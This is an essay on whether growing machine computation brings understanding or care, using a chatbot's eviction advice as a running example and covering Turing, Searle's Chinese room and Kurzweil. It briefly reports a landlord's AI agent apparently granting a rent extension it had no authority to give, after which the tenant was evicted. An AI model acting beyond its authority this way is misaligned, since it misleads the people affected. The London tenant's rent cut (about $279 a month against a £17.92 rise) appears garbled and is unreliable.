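# Whether growth in machine computation amounts to understanding or caring about human problems

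## What is being asked when people say computing power is not understanding or care?

Philosophers of artificial intelligence have long asked whether a machine that calculates can also understand or care. Computers follow rules for handling symbols, and each generation has done so faster and on a larger scale. Some writers expect this growth to bring understanding of human problems and concern for the people who have them. Others think no amount of computing power is enough for either. The question was once mostly philosophical, but it now bears on daily life because people take their troubles to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives.

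### One reply, three questions

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have been out of work for 18 months and have received an eviction notice. A few seconds later, the chatbot says how hard this must be, asks where they live and what date is on the notice, explains that in many places a landlord who has served notice still needs a court order before evicting a tenant, and lists some free sources of housing advice.

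Whether the reply is useful is a question about capability, meaning what a system can get done, judged by results regardless of how or why it gets them. Whether the system grasps the situation is a question about understanding, which means knowing what something means and how its parts fit together. Someone who understood this situation would see that 18 months without wages probably means no savings, so "pay off the arrears" is hardly advice, and that the date matters because a deadline runs from it. Whether it matters to the system what happens to this person is a question about care, which means being moved by how someone actually fares, so that their condition affects what one does.

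Being useful, understanding a problem and caring about it do not imply one another. For example, a housing charity's leaflet can be very useful without understanding anything, and a friend can care a great deal without knowing any housing law.

Usefulness is the easiest to check, because we can look at what happened. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who challenged a rent rise of £17.92 a month. He looked up comparable flats himself and had an AI model draft and check his case, and the tribunal cut his rent by about $279 a month. Other tenants have done worse. In *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (2026), Rania Bouzekrai, a law student at a University of Sussex housing clinic, describes a client who arrived with nine legal grounds and a confident argument shaped by AI. The client's problems were real,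 but some of the advice was incomplete and some was "subtly but significantly off". *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction* (Thorsen, 2026) reports a lawsuit over ChatGPT's rent advice, though the man's allegations remain unproven. These few anecdotes can't establish a success rate, but they are the right kind of evidence for a question about capability.

Tone is a poor guide to whether a writer understands or cares. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, describes Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina who owed $4,000 in rent. Emails from the leasing office agreed to a later payment date and apologized for the hole in her bathroom ceiling. Mack thought a member of staff had written them, partly because they mentioned her bathroom, but the writer was the landlord's AI agent. The landlord evicted her anyway, and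 the leasing agent allegedly called the extension a mistake. Nobody could tell from the emails whether the AI agent understood what an extension is or knew that it had no authority to grant one, and they are even weaker evidence of whether it cared what happened to her.

Someone who denies that AI systems understand can still accept that they get hard questions right. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. When ChatGPT launched three years earlier, no system could do either reliably. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) cites a test on scientific literature in which an AI agent reached 85.2%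 precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week per set of questions. The systems of late 2026 are stronger than the ones behind these results.

### What computation is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) recounts that before automatic computing machines, many thousands of people called "computers" did numerical work by rote in business, government and research. They used what logicians call effective methods. An effective method is a finite set of exact instructions that, if followed without error, produces its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so.

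The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea exact by comparing a person who computes to a very simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states. A tape marked off into squares runs through it, and it scans one square at a time. What it does next depends only on its present state and the symbol on that square: it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 by turns for ever, and needs four states:

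- in the first, it prints 0, moves right and goes to the second;
- in the second, it moves right and goes to the third;
- in the third, it prints 1, moves right and goes to the fourth;
- in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first.

Later in the paper, Turing imagined a person who does one step of a calculation at a sitting and leaves a note on how to continue. The note and the symbols on the tape together determine how the work proceeds, so a different person could do each step, and none of them would need to know what the calculation was for. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do whatever any other such machine would do if given a description of that machine on its tape. Modern computers are, in outline, universal machines.

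The mathematician David Spivak (2026) points out in *Who cares about a computation?* that Turing kept the mechanism of human computing but left out the motive. The people who did the computing had reasons to do it well, perhaps the mission, their family, or a love of mathematics. Spivak does not consider the omission a flaw, because motive had no bearing on the problem Turing was solving.

A worker can follow an effective method without insight, but that does not mean that nothing built from such steps could have insight. The philosopher John Searle and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagree about whether something could.

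### How a language model comes to produce the reply

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text rather than program with rules about subjects such as evictions. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections (the "weights").

In the first stage, pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. After "thank", to borrow an example from the law scholar Hannah Yee-Fen Lim (2026), in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, the token "you" should get a high one. The training procedure changes the weights so as to lower an average penalty:

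$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave "you" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of text, including tenancy law, advice columns and posts by people who have lost their homes. A network that predicts this text well has learned a lot about how those things are related. The dispute is over whether learning this amounts to understanding.

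Developers then shape the model's conduct as an assistant through post-training. They train it on instructions paired with good responses and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences among replies into a reward signal. Lin stresses that both methods change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter over a neutral core. Lin also observes that such training encourages first-person, socially reassuring responses. Raters tend to prefer replies like the opening line about how hard this must be, which could explain the line without any concern on the model's part. The model may still be concerned, but the line is weak evidence of it.

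The model's weights no longer change by the time the tenant's message arrives. The message enters the model's temporary context, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The product around the model may store the conversation or search the web for local housing law, but neither changes the weights.

### Three kinds of growth

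"Computers are getting more powerful" can mean several things, and the debate tends to run them together.

More computing power can mean chips that do more operations per second. According to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Turing machine with enough time and tape can compute any function that a conventional digital computer can, leaving aside random outside inputs. Speed adds no new kind of operation. A clerk with unlimited time and paper could run the same program as a data centre, but only the data centre would finish in time to help someone facing eviction. If speed helps with understanding, it most plausibly does so by making some program or training run practical for the first time.

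More computing power can also mean more compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. (People also use the word more loosely for the chips themselves or their speed.) Faster chips let a developer do the same training in less time, which leaves compute unchanged, or more training in the same time, which increases it. In pretraining, more compute allows a larger network and more text, and the model's predictions improve smoothly, along the power-law curves that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) and other works call scaling laws. Developers can also use more compute when the model answers, by having it generate intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from this method and from post-training techniques,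 and less from model size alone.

Finally, it can mean greater capability, whatever the cause. Some of the causes have little to do with compute. Lin cites a test of up-to-date factual knowledge on which OpenAI's GPT-4 became 32.6 to 49.0% more accurate when it could use retrieved documents, though the underlying model was the same. In a medical trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than that control group. In a follow-up that changed only the workflow, the doctor and the AI system each made an independent assessment, and the system then wrote a synthesis of the two. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

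Many arguments move from computing speed to capability, or from capability to understanding, without justifying the step. The argument "Chips are a thousand times faster, so machines will soon understand us" assumes that someone will use the speed to raise capability, and that this kind of capability amounts to understanding. Sceptics also leave something out when they dismiss all progress as more processing, because some of it comes from new ways of training.

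### Terms from the philosophy of mind

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, as a thought of Paris is about Paris. It has no special connection to intending. The word "eviction" in the chatbot's reply is about an eviction, at least for the tenant who reads it. The dispute is over whether the word is about an eviction in its own right within the system (original intentionality) or only because people interpret it that way (derived intentionality).

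Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Turing's little machine uses only syntax, so it would work the same way if 0 stood for "evicted" and 1 for "safe".

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, fear is roughly the state that danger tends to cause and that tends to lead to flight. An early version, machine functionalism, took mental states to be the states of a kind of Turing-style automaton with sensory inputs and motor outputs, according to an old entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If functionalism is right, being made of silicon does not prevent a machine from understanding or caring. But adding more silicon would not guarantee either, because the machine also has to be organised in the right way.

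Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience: what it is like to taste coffee, or to open a letter and find an eviction notice in it.

Consciousness is a separate question because one can define understanding and caring without it, and many people do. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if its behaviour is good enough, and model-based accounts, on which it also needs satisfactory internal representations of the world. Neither kind mentions feeling. Lin also leaves feeling out of "functional understanding", which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Lin distinguishes this from human-like understanding, which is embodied and experiential, and holds that current models have functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human-like kind. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for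 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives experience more weight. A model can learn from text how people talk about quenching thirst, but it has never been thirsty, and the *Primer* counts this as a disadvantage in understanding the deeper meanings of words. By that standard, a system that has never dreaded losing a home is missing part of what "eviction" means, even if it gives good advice.

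Accounts of caring divide in a similar way. Some require feeling, which would rule out a system without consciousness, while others require only that the tenant's actual condition guide what the system does, which is perhaps possible without consciousness. Spivak suspects that some of the current interest in consciousness is interest in care, and proposes asking separately how sense gets made and how care gets instilled. This approach is practical because researchers have no agreed test for phenomenal consciousness, and if everything depended on it, they could not settle questions about understanding and caring until they had one.

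### The main positions

Some hold that more computation, with methods much like today's, will be enough to bring understanding and perhaps concern as well. One argument for this view is based on compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) credits Ilya Sutskever, a leading architect of today's models, with the observation that training a network to predict the next word drives it to compress its data. It also points to a computational tradition that treats compression as central to understanding. But the paper raises a serious doubt, since a shorter encoding of what the astronomer Tycho Brahe already understood about the heavens would not help anyone understand them better.

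Others hold that a system that understands or cares will need a great deal of computation, but also something else, such as a different design, a body or a different kind of training. Gary Marcus, whom the *Primer* cites, is close to this view on understanding. In 2020 he argued for hybrid systems that reason over explicit knowledge.

The remaining view is that computation is the wrong sort of thing to become understanding or concern, however much it grows. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large models automate language rather than cognition, because they work on regularities in human text rather than representations of the world. Lim grants that their processing power sometimes surpasses that of humans, but sees only "a semblance of intelligence" in the result. The claim about representations is a factual one and is disputed, since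 Lin describes the same kind of model as having rich internal representations.

The answer can differ for understanding and for caring. Spivak expects that computers may take over much of human cognitive labour and writes that "Present-day computers do not care", but bets that someone will invent one that does.

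## What would it take to understand something, beyond giving right answers about it?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer off a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates it from a law of physics:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

Here $d$ is distance, $t$ is time and $g$ is acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so after 2 seconds the object should have fallen 19.6 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right. EQUATION gets only 76% because its formula ignores air resistance. Which of them understands falling objects better?

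If understanding means getting answers right, LOOK-UP understands. If right answers are only evidence of understanding, and understanding depends on how a program reaches them, EQUATION is the better candidate, because it contains the relation between time and distance. Two scientists could agree on every fact about both programs and still disagree about which one understands. Much of the argument about AI is similar, and more test results won't settle it until people say what they think the results show.

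Chen and colleagues also want people to specify which system they mean and what it is supposed to understand. "The chatbot" in the eviction example could mean the language model alone, or the model plus a web search for local law. It could be expected to understand housing law or this tenant's situation, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other.

### Reliable behaviour

In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) distinguishes three views of what it means to understand human language. On the mapping view, words have a fixed relation to what they describe, and understanding them means having access to that relation. People who hold this view often think that only humans have this access. On the reliability view, a system understands if others can count on it to respond sensibly, whatever happens inside it. On the representation view, a system understands a remark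 if the remark produces an internal state similar enough to the one the speaker intended. Moore rejects the mapping view because it separates what words mean from how people use them.

People usually judge whether someone understands by how reliably they respond. In Moore's example, Alisha writes "I'm unhappy" and Bowen replies "Why aren't you happy?", and she can tell that he understood without looking inside his head. The view also has a precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, so that someone who can use "bottle" properly in different settings understands it.

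On this view, the evidence for understanding is performance across varied cases, especially new ones. If LOOK-UP's table covers only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION does, so someone who judges by behaviour can still prefer EQUATION. But a bigger table would remove this difference. Moore considers the extreme case, a table with a sensible reply to every possible input. Many people would still deny that it understood anything, even though its behaviour would be faultless.

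Nobody could build a table that stored a reply to every possible message. There are $10^{400}$ ways to string together 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones alone would be far too many to store. A system that replies well to a very wide range of messages must therefore work its replies out from something more compact. *Why We Care About Understanding* makes the general point that a system need not separately store what it can predict. Reliability over a wide enough range is therefore good evidence of some inner structure, although we can't tell from it what the structure is.

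People also expect related abilities to go together. Someone who can explain why a boiler failed can usually say what would fix it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that inferring one ability from another is risky with language models. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next panel. Some jurors have expertise, others count how often a name comes up, and nobody presides, but the jury must return a single verdict. In a model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output in roughly this way. A good explanation from a model is therefore weaker evidence about its next prediction than one from a person would be. A model can also have a sound method for a problem and still answer badly if other mechanisms outweigh it.

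### Internal models

For model-based accounts of understanding, the most direct evidence comes from looking inside the system. *Why We Care About Understanding* defines understanding as having a mental model that captures how the parts of a subject relate and makes prediction possible. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) adds that the model must track real regularities and have stable links to the thing it models. Freeborn thinks current deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding, partly because they connect the parts of a subject only weakly. In physics, by comparison, a model that includes Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

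AI researchers often call such a structure a world model. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) equates understanding with having reliably consistent world models. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues instead that tracking the state of the world and how it changes is not enough for understanding, though it leaves open that AI systems could understand in some other way. In the eviction case, for example, a program could record every stage, from notice to hearing to court order, and predict which comes next, without representing anything about why a landlord has to go to court.

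A system can also contain a structure that has no effect on its behaviour. Chen and colleagues point out that we might not say someone understands gravity if they kept misapplying Newton's law, even if research showed that their brain encoded it. This is a problem for Moore, who holds that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding and that the right internal representation is sufficient. Both claims can be true only if anything with the right representation also behaves reliably, and competing mechanisms in a language model could prevent that. Queloz and Beckmann propose the stricter condition that a model must have sound mechanisms and use them in the right cases, and that those mechanisms must control its output. This seems a sensible fix, though it is much harder to check than a test score.

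### Causal knowledge and "what if" questions

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer gave an influential definition of understanding in 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* summarises it as having causal knowledge about concepts and knowing how those concepts fit into hierarchies. In this definition, concepts are internal mental models of outside things and of oneself.

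We can test for causal knowledge by asking what would have happened if things had been different, such as if the tenant had paid the arrears yesterday or the landlord had already been to court. Someone who understands evictions knows which of these changes matters and what else changes with it, unlike someone who has only noticed that court orders and evictions tend to occur together.

A common worry is that language models are in that second position, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting which words go together, and correlations may not yield causes. The worry is reasonable but not decisive, because a model also has to predict the many explanations and answers to "what if" questions that text contains, such as advice on what happens if a tenant misses the hearing. Mitchell remains sceptical. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she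 discusses why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" like humans and how researchers could measure machine cognition better.

Queloz and Beckmann use a medical case to show why causal knowledge matters in practice. A doctor asks an AI model about a puzzling patient, and the model suggests an unusual diagnosis. Even if the model scores 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, she can't tell from that whether to trust it here, since it could have earned the score partly through shortcuts that fail on odd cases. She could look up how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wanted to find out. It would help her to know whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease or only on words that often appear together in case reports. Queloz and Beckmann argue that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy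 ones ends up asking about understanding, whether or not they use the word.

This is a good argument against dismissing the question as idle, but it doesn't show that the doctor needs everything people have meant by "understanding". She can decide whether to trust the diagnosis without knowing whether the model feels anything.

The causal account overlaps with the others. A researcher can test for causal understanding in a system's behaviour, by scoring its answers to "what if" questions, or in its internal structure, by looking for a representation of what depends on what. The account mainly adds a view about which answers and structures matter most.

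### Shallow and deep understanding of language

Brain research suggests that people themselves often understand language only shallowly. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) argue that the brain's core language system extracts only an approximate meaning. For deep understanding, it has to pass information to other systems, a process they call exportation. Those systems build models of the minds, objects and places that the words describe.

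The core language system is a network in the brain's left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog, so it doesn't seem to check sentences against knowledge of the world. Severe damage to it can leave people's grasp of concepts intact. Casto and colleagues conclude that this system contains only knowledge of how people talk about things. They add that this may be enough for exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist or half-listening to a spouse's complaints.

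The best evidence for exportation concerns other people's minds. A region near the back of the brain's right side responds strongly when a story requires readers to work out what a character believes, but not when a logically similar story requires an inference about a physical representation. The region also responds when people read about beliefs with no question to answer, or watch silent films that call for the same kind of thinking.

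The evidence is thinner for most other systems, and some studies have found no sign of exportation. Activity in the right region doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person can try to picture a situation and fail. Researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

We can't infer from a model's training on text whether it builds a model of the tenant's situation or draws only on how people talk about evictions. Casto and colleagues treat early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of shallow processing, but they don't extend that judgement to every language model. Developers now combine models with vision, memory and logic tools, and some models trained only on text have developed specialised parts for language and for other kinds of thinking, without anyone building these in. Whether deep understanding needs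 separate modules is still an open question.

### Whether understanding needs felt experience

The case for making felt experience part of understanding is strongest when the subject is somebody's life. The philosopher Stephen Turner, whom Chen and colleagues quote, gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what "love" is. The mother isn't correcting the girl's vocabulary; she means that her daughter hasn't yet had the experience. Grief is similar, since it is plausible that truly understanding a grieving person takes some sense of what grief is like. (The philosopher John Haugeland made a different demand, that understanding requires caring.)

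In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) says he thinks experience matters much less than people suppose. Masley separates phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, from what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. An AI system could have access consciousness without subjective experience. Without assuming that any model has feelings, Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on aspects of access consciousness that current models can replicate.

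Masley's main target is a popular picture of the mind, which he calls folk Cartesianism after René Descartes. Masley, in *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, breaks it down into three intuitions:

- a unified self floats above our mental processes and observes them;
- we know our own inner experience with complete certainty;
- all knowledge rests on first-person experience.

On this view, thinking, understanding and feeling always occur together, so a machine with no inner observer has none of them. If this view is wrong, we can ask separately whether a machine thinks, understands or feels. Masley compares understanding with lifting. Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate.

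The comparison shows that a word once tied to conscious beings can come to apply to things that aren't conscious, but not that "understand" is such a word. Experience was never part of what lifting a crate meant, and it may well be part of understanding grief. Masley's argument is therefore more convincing for understanding housing law than for understanding how it feels to face losing a home, a difference his "mostly" allows for.

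Lin's view is closer to Masley's than it sounds, though Lin grants current models only functional understanding. Lin's signs of functional understanding are systematic generalisation, learning from context and multistep reasoning, which is much the same competence Masley has in mind. Lin says models lack a body, learning that continues after training, and a stable internal state of the right kind. None of these is itself a feeling, and a robot with a good memory might have all three.

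Part of what remains is a disagreement about whether the word "understanding" applies to functional understanding or only to something more. This can matter in practice because, as Masley notes, people who deny that AI "really" thinks often go on to infer that it can't discover anything new. Even if AI lacks feeling, that conclusion doesn't follow.

Whether understanding love requires feeling it is partly a factual question. Chen and colleagues suggest that understanding love consists in having an internal model of it, but that experiencing love might be the only way to build that model. If that is right, a system without feelings should make mistakes about love, grief or dread that no amount of reading would correct. If it makes no such mistakes, perhaps because it has learned enough from people who described their feelings, then experience wasn't needed to build the model. Someone could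 still insist that the system doesn't understand, but that would be a claim about its inner life, which tests of its answers can't settle.

It is uncertain whether AI has an inner life. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming calls both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious" dubious. Some philosophers avoid the problem by leaving awareness out of their accounts of understanding. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, the philosopher Henk de Regt takes this approach, and he and his colleagues have begun work on a possible benchmark for degrees of understanding in humans and machines.

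### The eviction reply under each account

Suppose researchers have studied the chatbot that answered the tenant, and agree on what they found. It replies sensibly to 95 of 100 rewordings of the message. Its internal activity tracks who owes whom money and what stage the case has reached. But if the tenant adds that a court made an eviction order last week, the chatbot often still says the landlord will need to get one first. Nobody has found any sign that it feels anything.

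Someone who holds the reliability view could say the chatbot understands the tenant's problem fairly well, since it nearly always handles it. They would rate its understanding lower if they also expected it to handle messages with changed facts. On a simple model-based account, it also understands a good deal, because its internal states match the structure of the case. Queloz and Beckmann would be harder to satisfy, because the chatbot represents the stage of the case but that representation doesn't reliably control its advice.

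On a causal account, the machine doesn't understand the role of the court order in an eviction. It has learned that evictions involve court orders, but not what changes once a court issues one. Someone who holds the mapping view and thinks only humans have access to meaning would say that the machine understands nothing, whatever the researchers found.

On an experiential account, the chatbot probably doesn't understand the tenant. Lin would allow it some functional understanding of housing problems. Masley wouldn't count the lack of feeling against it but could count the mistake about the court order. Masley says many people use "thinking" to mean carrying a line of reasoning through to an unfamiliar case, and the chatbot failed to do that.

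### What would count as a failure to understand

On the reliability view, a failure to understand has to show up in what the system does. The chatbot might answer the original message correctly but make mistakes when another tenant gives the same facts in a different order or in broken English. One mistake would not be enough to show that it doesn't understand, because people make mistakes too. *Understanding Large Language Models* warns against concluding that a whole capacity is missing because of failure on one kind of task, since such capacities come in degrees and vary between people.

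On a model-based account, the chatbot can give a good reply without understanding the problem. It may ask for the date on the notice only because advice columns usually do, with nothing inside it that connects the date to a deadline. A causal failure is easier to catch, because the advice stays the same when an important fact changes, or changes when only an unimportant one does, such as the tenant's name.

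A shallow reader, in Casto and colleagues' sense, could follow every sentence of the message without working out the situation it describes. Such a reader might advise someone who has just said they are out of work to save part of each month's wages.

If understanding requires experience, the chatbot could make no mistakes and still not understand what the tenant is going through. It could give the advice a well-informed friend would give, and change that advice whenever the facts required it.

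## Can symbol manipulation produce meaning if there is enough of it?

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) describes a case in which Searle thought someone could give faultless answers in a language without understanding it, contrary to what people usually assume. The case, known as the Chinese room, is the best-known argument that a computer can't understand anything just by running a program. If the argument works, it applies to programs of any size on machines of any speed.

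### The Chinese room

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

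Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules are for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and for choosing which symbols to pass out of the room. They identify every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he passes out answers. Eventually the rules are so well written, and Searle follows them so well, that his answers read just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the story is about.

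The argument goes as follows:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs that program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Ten years later, Searle gave a more general version of the argument in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990). He argued that programs are purely syntactic, minds have semantic contents, and syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, so a program by itself is not enough for a mind. Here he uses the Chinese room to support the third premise.

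Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial brain made of something else might think too. But it would need the brain's power to cause mental states, and he denied that a program alone could provide this. He held that computers understand nothing at all, whereas he at least understood a little German.

### Could the whole room understand?

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese but think he is only the processor in a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he goes. According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese.

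Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do every step in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He added that if a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since we can describe it as processing information.

The memorising answer rests on the doubtful assumption that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of that person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites Jack Copeland's example of modules in our brains that solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though few of us could solve one on paper. Other critics hold that running the program might create a second mind, separate from Searle's. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall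 it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't be Searle's, because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is not him, so we can infer little from his ignorance about whether anyone does.

But Searle's critics haven't shown that the system understands, either. Searle complained that they simply insist that it does. Their main evidence is that its answers are good, which is the kind of evidence he had challenged. The systems reply weakens his argument that nothing in the room understands, but it doesn't explain how the symbols could come to mean anything to the system.

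### A robot body and a simulated brain

According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, it could see hamburgers and pick them up, and its symbols might then have meaning.

Searle pointed out that this already gives up strong AI as he defined it, because it adds causal connections with the world to the program. He also thought the connections wouldn't help. If he sat inside the robot, some of the symbols reaching him would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this, and would only have more symbols to match. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head may simply be the wrong kind of connection, and that it doesn't follow that no connection would work. Searle's point about the definition seems right, but it does little damage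 to someone who wants to build a machine that understands and doesn't mind giving it a camera. (Whether such connections could give a machine original intentionality, as opposed to the derived kind, is a further dispute.)

The brain-simulator reply involves a different program, one that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story. Its proponents argue that if the speaker understands the story, the simulation must too.

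Searle imagined a man operating water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man has turned all the right valves, the answers come out in Chinese. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, and that the two together did not either. He argued that the setup copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

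This answer is weaker than the original argument. In the room, Searle could at least report that he himself didn't understand. With the pipes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he relies on our feeling that waterworks don't understand things. But a brain examined one neurotransmitter at a time seems no more likely to understand. Zenon Pylyshyn raised another problem for Searle in 1980. Suppose surgeons gradually replace someone's brain cells with chips that respond to signals exactly as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before but, if Searle is right, would at some point stop meaning anything by it, which is hard to believe, though not contradictory.

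All of Searle's answers rely on a distinction between simulating something and duplicating it. He argues that a simulation of understanding doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated fire won't burn down the neighbourhood and a simulated rainstorm won't leave anyone wet. The comparison works only if understanding is like fire or rain, and simulating some things does produce the real thing. If a computer simulates a person working out a route through a city, the route it produces is a real route that someone can follow. Searle would say that only the person reading the route knows it is one. That may be right, but the comparison can't settle whether simulated understanding is real, because people have to decide that before they accept the comparison.

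### The 1999 dispute over faster computers

Computing power hardly came up in Searle's 1980 argument. It became the main subject in 1999, when he reviewed Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in the speed and capacity of computers since the 1940s, an increase by a factor of more than 4 billion. He expected computers to exceed human intelligence very soon, and people to move their minds onto better hardware within a few decades.

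Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but called these successes irrelevant to the questions about human consciousness and cognition. His main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, while a good human player might consider a few hundred in all. It typically searched through 12 levels of move and countermove, scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, and worked backwards from those scores to choose a move.

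Searle moved his thought experiment to a chess room to argue that Deep Blue's computation was not understanding. A man who has never heard of chess receives symbols, looks up what to do in a book and passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for positions and moves, and if the book is good enough, he wins. People outside think he is a fine player, but he doesn't know he is playing a game. Searle concluded that Deep Blue didn't know either. In his view, Kasparov was competing against a team of engineers and programmers.

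Searle's strongest statement about computing power was that more of it "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine." He thought that to build one, we would first have to find out how the brain causes consciousness and then make something with an equally effective mechanism, much as engineers made artificial hearts.

In The New York Review of Books of 20 May 1999, Kurzweil complained that Searle had caricatured the book. He said it treats enough computing power as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, because the power also has to be organised in the right way. He expected researchers to learn how to do this by studying the brain in microscopic detail. He cited Deep Blue to show how differently machines and people then played chess, but he thought engineers could build machines that worked more as people do.

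Kurzweil also attacked the Chinese room. He argued that a competent questioner would soon expose a system that didn't understand language, so a room that answers convincingly without understanding is a contradiction. He said a program good enough to answer convincingly would be as complex as a human brain and billions of pages long, and the man in the room would need millions of years to follow it. The understanding would be spread across the whole pattern of the program and the man's notes. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. He answered the comparison to simulated stomachs by saying that he was proposing a "functionally equivalent" brain, and that a well-designed artificial stomach really could digest a pizza.

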